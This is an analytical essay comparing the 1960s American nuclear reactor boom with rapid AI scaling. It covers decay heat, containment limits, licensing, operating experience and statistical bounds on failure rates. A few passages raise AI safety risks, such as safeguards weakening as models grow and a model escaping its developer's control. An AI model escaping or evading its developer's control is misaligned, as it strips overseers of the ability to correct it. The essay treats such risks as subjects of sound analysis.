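# Nuclear reactor scale-up as a precedent for rapid AI capability scaling

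## The reactor scale-up of the 1960s and its comparison with AI

In the mid-1960s, American electric utilities began ordering nuclear power reactors in large numbers, many of them several times bigger than any reactor a utility had run. Manufacturers relied on calculations to enlarge their designs, and the federal government let construction begin while engineers were still studying how reactors that large would behave in an accident. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also build each new system at a much greater scale, with little time to learn from the last one. The reactor boom is therefore a possible precedent for AI, and it is well documented. How much AI developers can learn from it depends on the details, starting with how a reactor works.

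### How a light water reactor works

Nearly all the reactors that US utilities bought were light water reactors, which use uranium fuel and ordinary water to carry heat away from it. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind whose atoms split readily, so processing plants raise that share to about 3 per cent before fabricators press the uranium into pellets and load them into long metal tubes. When a neutron hits a uranium-235 atom, the atom can split, releasing heat and more neutrons, which can split further atoms. The water also slows the neutrons down, which makes them better at splitting uranium. The mass of fuel, called the core, sits with the water in a heavy steel container called the pressure vessel.

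Manufacturers sold two versions. Westinghouse developed the pressurized-water reactor from its work on submarine propulsion for the US Navy, as Walker recounts in *Containing the Atom* (1992), a history of reactor regulation. High pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling. This hot water passes through a steam generator, where it boils water in a separate loop, and that steam drives the turbine. General Electric's boiling-water reactor has a single loop, in which water boils around the fuel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. From the turbine onward, a nuclear plant is much like a coal plant. A nuclear plant's electrical output, measured in megawatts electric (MWe), is about a third of the heat its core produces, measured in megawatts thermal (MWt).

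Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by pushing neutron-absorbing rods into the core, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the elements left by split uranium atoms are radioactive and give off heat as they decay. This decay heat starts at a few per cent of full power and dwindles over days. In a 1,000 MWe plant, whose core produces about 3,000 MWt, it is initially on the order of a hundred megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if nothing removes it. A coal boiler has no equivalent source of heat once its fire is out.

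Reactor designers therefore planned for the loss of the ordinary cooling water, for instance through a broken pipe. The emergency core cooling system uses pumps, pipes, valves and tanks to put fresh water on the core, with duplicates in case one set fails. The containment, a strong steel or concrete building, often with a dome, surrounds the reactor and its steam equipment. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes it as the final line of defence, which would keep the radioactive material in even if every effort to cool the fuel failed. Whether the containment of a very large reactor would do so became the main safety worry of the late 1960s.

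### The boom in orders

At the start of 1961 the United States had three civilian power reactors in operation and twelve more planned or under construction, most of them small and experimental. Utility executives were cautious and already had coal plants that worked. A nuclear plant cost much more to build but promised cheap fuel for decades, so a buyer had to risk a large sum on an estimate of what a big reactor would cost, when nobody had built one.

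In 1963 General Electric offered a New Jersey utility a complete plant, Oyster Creek, at a fixed price, and accepted that it would probably lose money. The industry called this a turnkey contract because, in theory, the utility only had to turn a key. Westinghouse copied the offer. Over the next three years the two companies sold twelve plants this way and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them, and in 1966 both went back to selling only the reactor and its supporting systems. Philip Sporn, a former president of one of the country's largest power companies, told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that General Electric had based its price on extrapolation rather than experience. He was right, but the offers had already persuaded utilities to buy reactors.

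Utilities were also linking their grids and could sell surplus power to one another, so a very large plant no longer looked reckless. Coal was getting more expensive, and the public had begun to object to its smoke. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility in the middle of coal country, chose two General Electric reactors, and many analysts took this as proof that nuclear power had arrived. Sporn called the rush to order reactors the "great bandwagon market".

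| Year | Reactors ordered | Share of all new generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 17 per cent |
| 1966 | 20 | 36 per cent |
| 1967 | 31 | 49 per cent |
| 1968 | 17 | 47 per cent |

Walker and Wellock give four reactors for 1965. Walker's own count of seven seems more reliable because he itemizes it: three from each of the two big manufacturers and one gas-cooled reactor from a smaller firm.

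Nuclear plants had to be large to be economical. A plant twice as large does not need twice the land, control rooms or auxiliary equipment, so the cost of each kilowatt falls as the plant grows. Manufacturers reached larger sizes through what they called design by extrapolation, scaling up the components of smaller units without waiting to see how those units ran. They had done this with coal plants since the early 1950s, using stronger materials, computer-assisted design and generous margins of error, and for a decade it seemed to work. In November 1965 the president of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, called nuclear power "a developed, mature industry", although no utility had yet run a reactor of the size that manufacturers were selling.

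### The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and regulator

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had to judge these plants, also wanted them built. Congress created it in 1946, chiefly to run the weapons programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private companies and gave the AEC two more duties, to encourage commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock judge that these duties "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, showed that promotion took priority when he warned in 1955 that unnecessary regulation might kill the new industry at birth.

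Utilities needed AEC approval twice, first for a construction permit and again before loading fuel. The AEC would grant the permit without final technical data on safety if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk to the public. The second review was meant to settle any remaining questions. AEC officials knew this approach was debatable but saw no alternative if nuclear power was to develop quickly. While plants were few and small, the two-step process gave them time to investigate. Once the boom began, utilities had already spent heavily on large plants by the time the hardest questions came up.

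The regulators were also short of staff. The AEC employed about 7,000 people in the 1960s, but its regulatory staff grew only from 339 in 1964 to 540 in 1971. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff increased by about half while its licensing and inspection caseload increased by about 600 per cent. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation. Walker reports that other parts of the agency regarded the regulatory office as a backwater and found it convenient to keep the office small and overloaded.

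The AEC's licensing practice during the boom shows that it considered the evidence on commercial reactors insufficient. Under the 1954 Act, it could issue a commercial licence only after finding that a reactor type had "practical value", and it held that this finding required long operating experience. It therefore licensed commercial plants under the section of the Act meant for research, even as its chairman toured the country praising the arrival of nuclear power. Utilities did not mind, because the research licence spared them an antitrust review. Congress ended the practice in December 1970.

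Critics compared the AEC's double role to "letting the fox guard the henhouse". Walker and Wellock, who wrote their history for the agency's successor, think the charge partly unfair because the staff made pessimistic assumptions when evaluating designs and imposed many requirements that the industry resisted. Congress nonetheless split the AEC in 1974, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975. There is some statistical evidence that longer reviews improved safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a working paper, finds that where regulators spent 1 per cent longer reviewing a reactor's operating licence, the plant later had about 0.4 per cent fewer reportable safety events a month. The paper presents this as evidence that the split made plants safer. The correlation holds after many controls, but reactors that drew long reviews may have differed from the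 others in ways the controls do not capture, and a reportable event is much less serious than an accident.

### What scaling means in AI

The AI systems in this comparison are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A computer sets these numbers through training. It shows the network an enormous number of examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Scaling up a model means giving it more parameters, more data and more computation, usually all at once.

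Developers do this because average prediction error has fallen in a fairly smooth curve as the three quantities grew, across many sizes of model. A company can therefore estimate how well a larger model will predict text before paying to train it. Developers now also spend heavily on further training by trial and error after this first stage, and on letting a model compute for longer before it answers, so a single number no longer describes the size of an AI system the way megawatts describe the size of a reactor.

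Increasing size also has different effects in the two fields. A reactor five times as large makes five times as much electricity, and a utility in 1966 knew that this was what its plant was for. A larger AI model can do things that the smaller one could not do at all, including some that its developer did not set out to produce.

AI developers answer people alarmed by rapid AI scaling with a strategy called iterative deployment, in which they release a system while it is still fairly weak, watch how it fails in real use, and correct the failures before building and releasing something more powerful. The strategy is reasonable, and nuclear power is evidence for it. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) attributes the safe running of today's reactors to decades of effort that included "extensive trial and error", together with shared information, training and outside oversight.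 But the strategy works only if the failures are visible and small enough to survive, and if the corrections arrive before the next increase in scale. Reactor builders in the 1960s had a similar attitude but did not wait for corrections before scaling up. According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, a magazine history of the industry, they had not fully tested the emergency cooling systems of the big new plants and assumed that they could fix any problems as these arose.

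### The argument from precedent

Set out in steps, the comparison looks like this:

1. In the 1960s manufacturers and utilities enlarged reactors faster than they gathered operating experience, meaning what people learn from running a system in real use.
2. The large reactors had safety problems that more operating experience would have brought to light before utilities committed themselves to building.
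3. AI developers are enlarging their models faster than they gather operating experience.
4. AI developers should therefore expect safety problems that they could have found by waiting, and they will find them after they have committed themselves to the larger systems.

The historical claim about pace is solid. The claim that experience would have caught the problems is much weaker, because it treats two kinds of problem as one. Reactor experts began to worry about containment in 1966 and 1967, before any of the large plants had run, by reasoning about what the heat of a very large core would do. In small reactors, they trusted the building to hold even if the core melted, and they would have learned nothing about the containment problem from another ten years of running them. A delay would have allowed time for experiments on emergency cooling, which is a good reason to wait but a different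 one.

Other problems fit the argument as stated. After a stuck valve led to the partial melting of a core at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC recognized that similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants and that nobody had put the information together. The operating experience existed but had not been passed on between plants.

The same history can also support the opposite conclusion, that American utilities scaled up recklessly but the gamble succeeded. The containment at Three Mile Island held, and two decades of health studies found no rise in cancer around the plant that researchers could attribute to the accident. This is some evidence against the view that extrapolation leads straight to catastrophe, but it is weak evidence about the odds, since a reckless gamble can succeed by luck. The industry also suffered badly, as the last American orders of that era came in 1978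 and the utility that placed them later cancelled.

Some writers draw a lesson from reactors that has little to do with pace. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues that engineers first used added safety devices to control the inherent weaknesses of early reactors, but turned to inherently safe designs because such devices can fail, as at Chernobyl in 1986. It proposes that developers likewise instil values in an AI model throughout its training instead of patching its behaviour afterwards. Chernobyl is poor support for an argument about scaling, because the Soviet reactor had a different design from the American ones and no containment building, and its operators had switched off safety systems for a test. The American plants are the relevant evidence for what happens when reactor size increases faster than operating experience.

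### What other nuclear comparisons have been about

Surprisingly few people have compared AI with the reactor scale-up of the 1960s. When politicians and AI executives compare AI with nuclear technology, they usually mean the bomb. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent for regulating AI. The agency, founded in 1957, is best known for checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

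The scholarly literature shows the same tendency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies, found through academic databases and web searches, that explicitly use the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI. Hatz sorts them into four problem areas. One group studies the 1940s, when physicists tried to keep fission research secret and diplomats tried and failed to put atomic energy under international control. Another borrows from Cold War strategy, for example in the proposal that states would not seek AI dominance if rivals could sabotage their computing infrastructure. A third deals with treaties and international bodies, and often treats advanced chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium, the physical ingredient that governments can count and control.

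Only the remaining group concerns safety regulation inside a country, and Hatz calls it "a relatively new category". Hatz does not count the works in each area, but all those cited for this one date from 2024 or 2025, and many of them cover reactors alongside aviation, medicines or finance. They are about how mature regulators manage risk, assign liability or collect incident reports. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the same recent strand, draws four of its eight lessons from voluntary safety measures in nuclear power and the other four from aviation. Hatz's account of this group does not mention the 1960s, when the regulator was weak and reactor orders were arriving rapidly, although that period may resemble AI today more closely than the settled industry of later decades does.

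A common objection to all such comparisons is that the technologies are too different. AI is software with uses across the whole economy, private firms have led its development, and it changes quickly. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, and the review identifies three ways it helps. It supplies concepts. It also warns against approaches that failed for nuclear technology, or that worked for it but could not work for AI. Finally, it widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss, since governments once took seriously ideas that would now sound extreme.

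The reactor boom supplies exact terms, such as "operating experience" and "design by extrapolation", for matters that debates about AI tend to leave vague. The AEC's two-step licence is a warning about granting permission before questions are answered. The boom also widens the options for regulating AI. In 1971 the AEC limited the heat that reactors could generate, which in some cases would force a utility to run a plant below the power it had paid for. This precedent makes it easier to propose an equivalent rule for AI, which would hold a finished model below its full ability until its owner had resolved a particular doubt.

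Röhrlich holds that history offers lessons, not blueprints, and Hatz relays other scholars' warnings that a single case is a small sample and that history has no counterfactuals. Nobody can rerun the 1960s with slower reactor orders to see what would have changed. The four-step argument, however, is not only a warning but a prediction that AI will go the same way, so it depends on the two cases being alike in the respects that mattered.

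### Where the comparison could fail

The first point of comparison is pace, meaning how far reactor builders got ahead of operating experience and whether AI developers are further ahead. A reactor took years to build, while a new model can reach millions of people within weeks of its release, so a lead measured in years may mean something quite different in the two cases.

Reactor experts lost confidence in the containment building as a last barrier solely because reactors had grown larger. The corresponding question for AI is whether the safeguards on present models also weaken as the models grow, and whether the developer would know.

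Much depends on how well anyone can predict a system's behavior before building it. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that the physicist Enrico Fermi ran the first reactor safely in 1942 with almost none of a modern plant's precautions, because he had worked out beforehand what it would do. The essay argues that nobody understands AI models even a fraction as well. If so, the reactor precedent understates the risks of rapid AI scaling.

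People can learn from failures only if someone notices them and tells those who could act on them. For AI, the questions are whether a fault in a model is as noticeable as a leaking valve, and whether a company that finds one tells its competitors.

Some mistakes can be corrected afterwards. The NRC made utilities add equipment to existing plants at enormous expense, whereas a company can switch off a faulty AI model in minutes, unless it has published the weights and can no longer control the copies. It is an open question which harms from AI can be repaired, like a bad pipe, and which cannot be undone, like a release of radioactivity.

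Until 1975, the agency that regulated American reactors also had a duty to promote them. The industry created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, only after the Three Mile Island accident. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several new reactor companies are balking at joining it. Could AI firms create a similar body before they have an accident of their own, and would newer firms join?

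## How far each technology has run ahead of operating experience

Every builder of a new machine commits money before knowing how it will behave, so running ahead of experience is a matter of degree. Three numbers roughly measure it for both reactors and AI models. The size ratio is the size of the largest unit builders have committed to, divided by that of the largest anyone has run. The units committed are the number of machines of the new size that builders start before the first produces results. The learning lag is the time between the decision to build and those results. A single machine five times larger than its predecessors is an expensive experiment, but if builders start forty before the first has run, they have committed to the other thirty-nine before they can learn from it.

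### Reactors ordered in the 1960s

Walker gives the basic figures in *The Nuclear Industry and the Bandwagon Market*, a chapter of *Containing the Atom*. In December 1962 a group of utilities ordered a 550 MWe reactor for Haddam Neck, Connecticut, more than twice the size of any then running. An order for the 515 MWe Oyster Creek reactor followed in 1963. Manufacturers then designed reactors of 800 and 1,000 MWe, although operating experience still stopped at about 200 MWe. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority ordered two 1,065 MWe reactors for its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, each about 5.3 times that 200 MWe limit. The nuclear engineer Spinrad (1980), in *Scaling and Learning in Nuclear Energy*, rates Indian Point, an early plant in New York, at 265 MWe, which would lower the ratio to four.

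Oyster Creek began commercial operation in 1969, six years after it was ordered. In that time the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger plants, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 MWe. This count is conservative, since utilities placed 75 orders between 1965 and 1968. Haddam Neck started up in 1968, so for both plants the lag between order and operating experience was five or six years. Even then, the results applied only partly to the plants already under construction, because most of those were far larger.

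A fivefold increase in reactor size was not new. Spinrad lists a 5 MWe experimental boiling-water reactor that started up in 1956, the year General Electric signed the contract for the Dresden plant in Illinois. Walker rates Dresden at 180 MWe, 36 times the size. But Dresden was one plant, and commercial orders grew slowly for several years after it. In the mid-1960s, manufacturers scaled up by a smaller ratio at dozens of plants at once.

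Canada scaled up its own heavy-water reactors in smaller steps. By Spinrad's figures, its first plant of commercial size, Douglas Point, started up in 1968 and produced 206 MWe. The Pickering units of 1971 to 1973 produced 515 MWe each, 2.5 times as much, and the Bruce units of the late 1970s produced 740 MWe each, 1.4 times as much as Pickering's. Canada did not wait for operating results either, since it could hardly have built Pickering in the three years after Douglas Point started, but it ran ahead of experience by less and with fewer plants.

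### Why extrapolation seemed safe

Spinrad gives a rule of thumb for the savings that drew manufacturers to large plants. The cost of a plant depends mostly on how much material it contains, which grows with the surface area of its buildings and equipment, while output grows with their volume. Surface area grows as the two-thirds power of volume, so total cost grows roughly as $P^{2/3}$, where $P$ is the plant's output, and the cost per kilowatt falls roughly as $P^{-1/3}$. Going from 200 to 1,065 MWe should cut the cost per kilowatt by about 43 per cent.

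The rule stops working at some size, beyond which each extra megawatt costs more. Very large projects are harder to manage and take longer to build, so interest payments mount, and large components take longer to repair. The size at which this happens changes as builders learn, and nobody could have known it in 1966. Spinrad describes the early years of such an industry as a tension between two sensible aims: scaling up fast to compete as soon as possible, and keeping early plants small to learn from them while limiting losses. He suspects that there is a best path between the two but does not claim to know it.

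The engineering case for larger reactors rested on a decade of apparent success with coal plants, but coal plants had grown much more slowly. New baseload coal plants somewhat more than doubled in size over the 1950s, and their builders had half a century of experience with steam turbines. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which was generally friendly to nuclear power, said that reactor vendors had made a "far greater extrapolation in capacity" than anyone had ever made in one step with conventional plants.

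The record of large coal units had reassured reactor builders, but it was only a few years old, and by the late 1960s it looked worse. Utilities had hoped that their large new coal units would run like the old ones, but one executive complained, "They sure as hell don't." These problems became clear only after utilities had ordered the first large reactors. As those reactors neared completion, industry officials admitted to "opening-night jitters".

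### The same measures for AI

The nearest equivalent to megawatts is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, has estimated that the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, uses a second measure, the "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In its original data for 2019 to 2025, METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months.

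It has since grown faster. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

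Both trends can be compared with the time between releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and its successor, Opus 5.5, on 22 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

| Interval | Length | Training computation, at fivefold a year | Task length, doubling every 3.6 months |
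|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 60 days | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 days | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| One year | 365 days | 5 times | 10 times |
| Oyster Creek, order to operation | 6 years | about 16,000 times | about a million times |

These figures are estimated from trend growth rates and elapsed time. Neither company publishes the computation behind its models, and a new version number may mean more training of an existing model rather than a larger one. On these estimates, the step between neighbouring releases is far smaller than the step from 200 to 1,065 MWe. An AI developer on the fivefold trend would take about a year to grow by that much and would release several models along the way, which defenders of iterative deployment would cite in its favour. The last row shows how far AI developers would get ahead of operating experience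 if learning from a model took as long as learning from a reactor. It is not a forecast, since a million working weeks is about 19,000 years.

Developers learn from an AI model much faster than from a reactor, because users report faults within days of its release. But developers do not wait for public use of one model before they start the next. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises what METR found during eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. Three models finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October, and all three were still unreleased when METR published its report on 5 November. Anthropic had therefore trained the second and third before anyone outside had used the first, although its own staff were working with the models, which is a narrower kind of operating experience. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic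 released on 9 November, may be one of the three.

Competition adds to the number of releases. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that four companies released between 9 and 18 November. Two of the eight, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2, too soon to have used anything that Fable's users discovered.

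"Units" also means something different for AI. Utilities with 38 permits were building separate plants, and once the first was running, the owners of the other 37 could in principle learn from its problems. An AI company trains a model once and then runs as many copies as customers will pay for, so a flaw reaches every user on the first day. Three models in training are few next to 38 reactors, but each can be in use in more places than any reactor design ever was.

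### Computation, capability and hazard

A reactor core that produces five times the power holds about five times the radioactive material and gives off about five times the decay heat, so its hazard grows roughly in proportion to its size. Nobody has a comparable rule for AI. A model trained with five times the computation is not five times as capable, and nobody knows how much more dangerous it is, if at all.

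AI capability growth can speed up even when growth in training computation does not. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help to Anthropic's researchers. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If METR is right, someone who watched only the size of training runs would have missed the change, whereas a reactor regulator who knew a plant's megawatts could not have missed an increase in its scale.

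Task length is closer to capability but is still a poor measure of danger. METR's tasks cover only programming and AI research, and The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover, although worried readers often use it that way. Equal multiples of task length also do not mean equal increases in difficulty. The statistician Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps.

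The growth rate seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so "about a working week" could mean two days or more than two weeks.

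### Experience that only time can supply

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's distinction between learning by doing and learning by using helps to explain why reactor builders needed to wait. Hudson's *Learning-by-using* quotes Nemet's summary of it. Producers learn by doing when they improve a product by manufacturing more of it, while customers learn by using when they find out through long use how to run it better. After an airline has run a jet engine for ten years, for example, the cost of maintaining it may have fallen to 30 per cent of what it was at the start. Long use also reveals faults, and engineers discovered some of the metal fatigue in aircraft only after thousands of flights.

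In *Inside the Black Box* (1982), Rosenberg supports this by quoting the economist William Hughes on electric power. A blog post, *strict upper limits on the economical pace of advance (Nathan Rosenberg)* (2025), reproduces the passage. Hughes wrote in 1971, just as the first large reactors were starting up. He argued that the experience builders need before going larger "is related to time" and does not come from building more units of the same kind, since the worst problems may appear only after a few years of running. He thought the whole industry should build perhaps two or three pioneering units, or half a dozen at most, in the first two or three years after any major increase in scale. The 28 permits for plants of 800 to 1,100 MWe were about five times his upper limit, and the industry had them before the first pioneer had run.

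AI models don't corrode or crack, so the most familiar reason for waiting doesn't apply to them, but some failures would still take time to appear. A person who relies on a model for daily advice may come to harm over months, and attackers may need weeks to find a way past its safeguards. Developers now also sell models for long-running projects. Hughes's point applies almost unchanged to these, because a thousand copies working for one day provide no evidence about what a single copy does in its third week.

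Developers keep older models running, which lets operating experience accumulate. According to TecAdmin's list of release details, Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, which allows a full year of experience with it. At one release every 60 to 75 days, though, Anthropic will have released five or six successors by then.

### What millions of users can teach

The best objection to this argument is that AI developers gain operating experience much faster than reactor owners did. A reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year, is a single trial. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, and in a few days they have many times more conversations than there have been reactor-years in history. If experience is what matters, AI developers may know more about a two-month-old model than utilities knew about a ten-year-old reactor.

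A simple piece of statistics shows how much such trials can prove. Suppose that a failure happens with probability $p$ in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, one can be fairly sure the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

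For reactors, the rule sets only a weak limit on the accident rate. Spinrad lists the first substantial American power reactors as Shippingport (started in 1957), Dresden (1960), Yankee (1961) and Indian Point (1962). By the end of 1966, the year of the Browns Ferry order, the four had run for about 24 reactor-years, and no core had melted. The rule of three puts the rate of core melting below 3/24, or about one in eight per reactor-year. At that rate, the 75 reactors that utilities ordered between 1965 and 1968 would have had about nine meltdowns a year. Nobody believed the risk was anywhere near that high, but they based this on engineering judgement and almost not at all on the operating record. To show by experience alone that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, utilities would have needed 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or three centuries with a hundred plants,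 which is why engineers later turned to calculating accident rates.

An AI service that handles 100 million conversations a day, a round number used for illustration, handles a billion in ten days. If a particular failure has not occurred by then, its rate is below three in a billion. A fault that occurs in one conversation in a million would occur a hundred times a day, and somebody would run into it within the first hour or so. By contrast, a reactor fault with a 1 in 100 chance per reactor-year would occur on average once every 25 years across the four early plants. The objection is therefore right for ordinary faults, provided that people recognise them.

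Heavy use gives much weaker evidence about disasters. At 100 million conversations a day, $T$ days without a failure put an upper bound of $3/(10^8\,T)$ on the failure rate per conversation. Multiplying by the 100 million daily conversations gives a bound of $3/T$ failures a day, because the number of conversations cancels out. Sixty days without a failure, the interval between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, are therefore compatible with one failure every 20 days, whether the model has had a million users or a billion. That rate is negligible if a failure is a bad answer to one person, but it is no reassurance if a failure is an attack on a power grid or an escape from the developer's control.

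The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and alike, but conversations with a model are not. A million requests for help with an email give the developer almost no evidence about how the model behaves when it controls a company's computers. The relevant trials for any particular risk may be a tiny fraction of the total.

### Whether experience carries over to the next model

All of these figures cover one model in the uses people have found for it so far. Utilities faced a more severe version of this limitation, because 24 reactor-years with plants of 265 MWe or less did not test a 1,065 MWe plant at all. An AI developer can use its experience with one model to judge the next only if the two behave alike in the ways that matter.

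There is some evidence that lessons do carry over from one model to the next. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safety tests found a lower overall rate of undesirable behaviour in that model than in its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Goel, in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, reports a similar claim about the model behind the November releases, which Anthropic says did as well as or better than recent versions on most measures of alignment. These are Anthropic's results for its own products, and the November model may have done worse on some measures. Still, a developer would struggle to produce such a record if it had learned nothing from its earlier models.

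Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, a fault he had thought was in the past. Most of the reactions he collected were also negative. This is one critic's reading of a model that had been out for less than two weeks, but Sam Altman conceded at the launch that OpenAI had more to do to make its new models pleasant to work with. If Mowshowitz is right, a fault that developers appeared to have corrected came back in a more capable model, and no amount of experience with the earlier models would have let them predict its return.

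New uses are as much of a problem as new models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's AI agents finished research tasks without human help. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing code for the software that serves finished models to users. Somebody who had only watched the agents monitor training would have expected far too much of them on the other two jobs, which an outsider might think closely related.

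Test scores are not a reliable guide to new uses either. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of capability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's time horizons increasingly overstate what AI can do on real research. If so, AI is becoming useful more slowly than the growth in task length implies. That is reassuring, but it also means that developers learn less from their tests than the scores suggest.

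Meanwhile, the range of uses keeps growing. According to Goel, Anthropic designed Fable 5.2 to coordinate more than 1,000 AI agents at once. However many conversations earlier models had with individual users, none of them tested this kind of coordination.

Old models can tell a developer only so much about a new one, because the new one may behave differently. If the developer thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance of a difference that matters, no number of clean conversations with the old model can make it more than about 90 per cent sure of the new one. To be surer, it has to test the new model itself. If it runs 30,000 realistic test conversations before release and none fails, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would still allow up to 10,000 failures on the first day.

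## Safeguards that stop being adequate as systems grow

Reactor builders scaled up so far beyond their operating experience partly because they trusted the containment building to hold any accident. In 1966 experts stopped believing this of large reactors, because containment buildings that were no weaker than before now had to hold much larger cores.

### How a larger core defeats the same building

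If the cooling systems fail after an accident, the containment has to withstand the effects of the fuel's decay heat. Engineers can estimate that heat with a simple formula:

$$\frac{P}{P_0} = 0.066\left[t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\right]$$

Here $P$ is the decay heat, $P_0$ is the core's thermal power when running, $t$ is the number of seconds since shutdown, and $T$ is the number of seconds the reactor ran before shutdown. For a reactor that ran for a year, $T$ is about 31.6 million. An hour after shutdown, $t$ is 3,600, so the first term is 0.194 and the second is 0.032. Multiplying the difference by 0.066 gives 0.0107, or about 1.1 per cent of full power. One second after shutdown, the formula gives 6.4 per cent, close to the 7 per cent that Walker gives as the peak.

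The percentages are the same for a reactor of any size. Dresden 2, which the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison announced in 1965, had a thermal power of 2,255 MWt. That was about three times the power of Dresden 1, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Dresden Nuclear Power Station* (1965). Browns Ferry, at 1,065 MWe, would have had a thermal power of roughly 3,200 MWt.

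| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Dresden 1 (about 750 MWt) | Dresden 2 (2,255 MWt) | Browns Ferry (about 3,200 MWt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 6.4 per cent | 48 MW | 144 MW | 205 MW |
| One minute | 2.7 per cent | 20 MW | 61 MW | 86 MW |
| One hour | 1.1 per cent | 8 MW | 24 MW | 34 MW |
| One day | 0.5 per cent | 4 MW | 11 MW | 15 MW |

This heat threatens the building mainly by making steam. Beyea and von Hippel (1982), in *Containment of a reactor meltdown*, estimate that about 300 tonnes of steam would raise the pressure by ten atmospheres even in a large containment like Three Mile Island's. Most containments were designed for three to four atmospheres, though some might withstand more than six. Turning 300 tonnes of boiling water into steam takes about 680,000 megajoules. After shutdown, a core the size of Browns Ferry's would release that much heat in a little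 under seven hours, and one the size of Dresden 1's in about two days. The larger core is only about four times as powerful but takes about a seventh of the time, because the smaller one releases much of the total after its heat output has fallen. These times leave out the heat that concrete and steel absorb and the water sprays that condense steam. Both slow the rise in pressure, and with a small core they have far more time to work.

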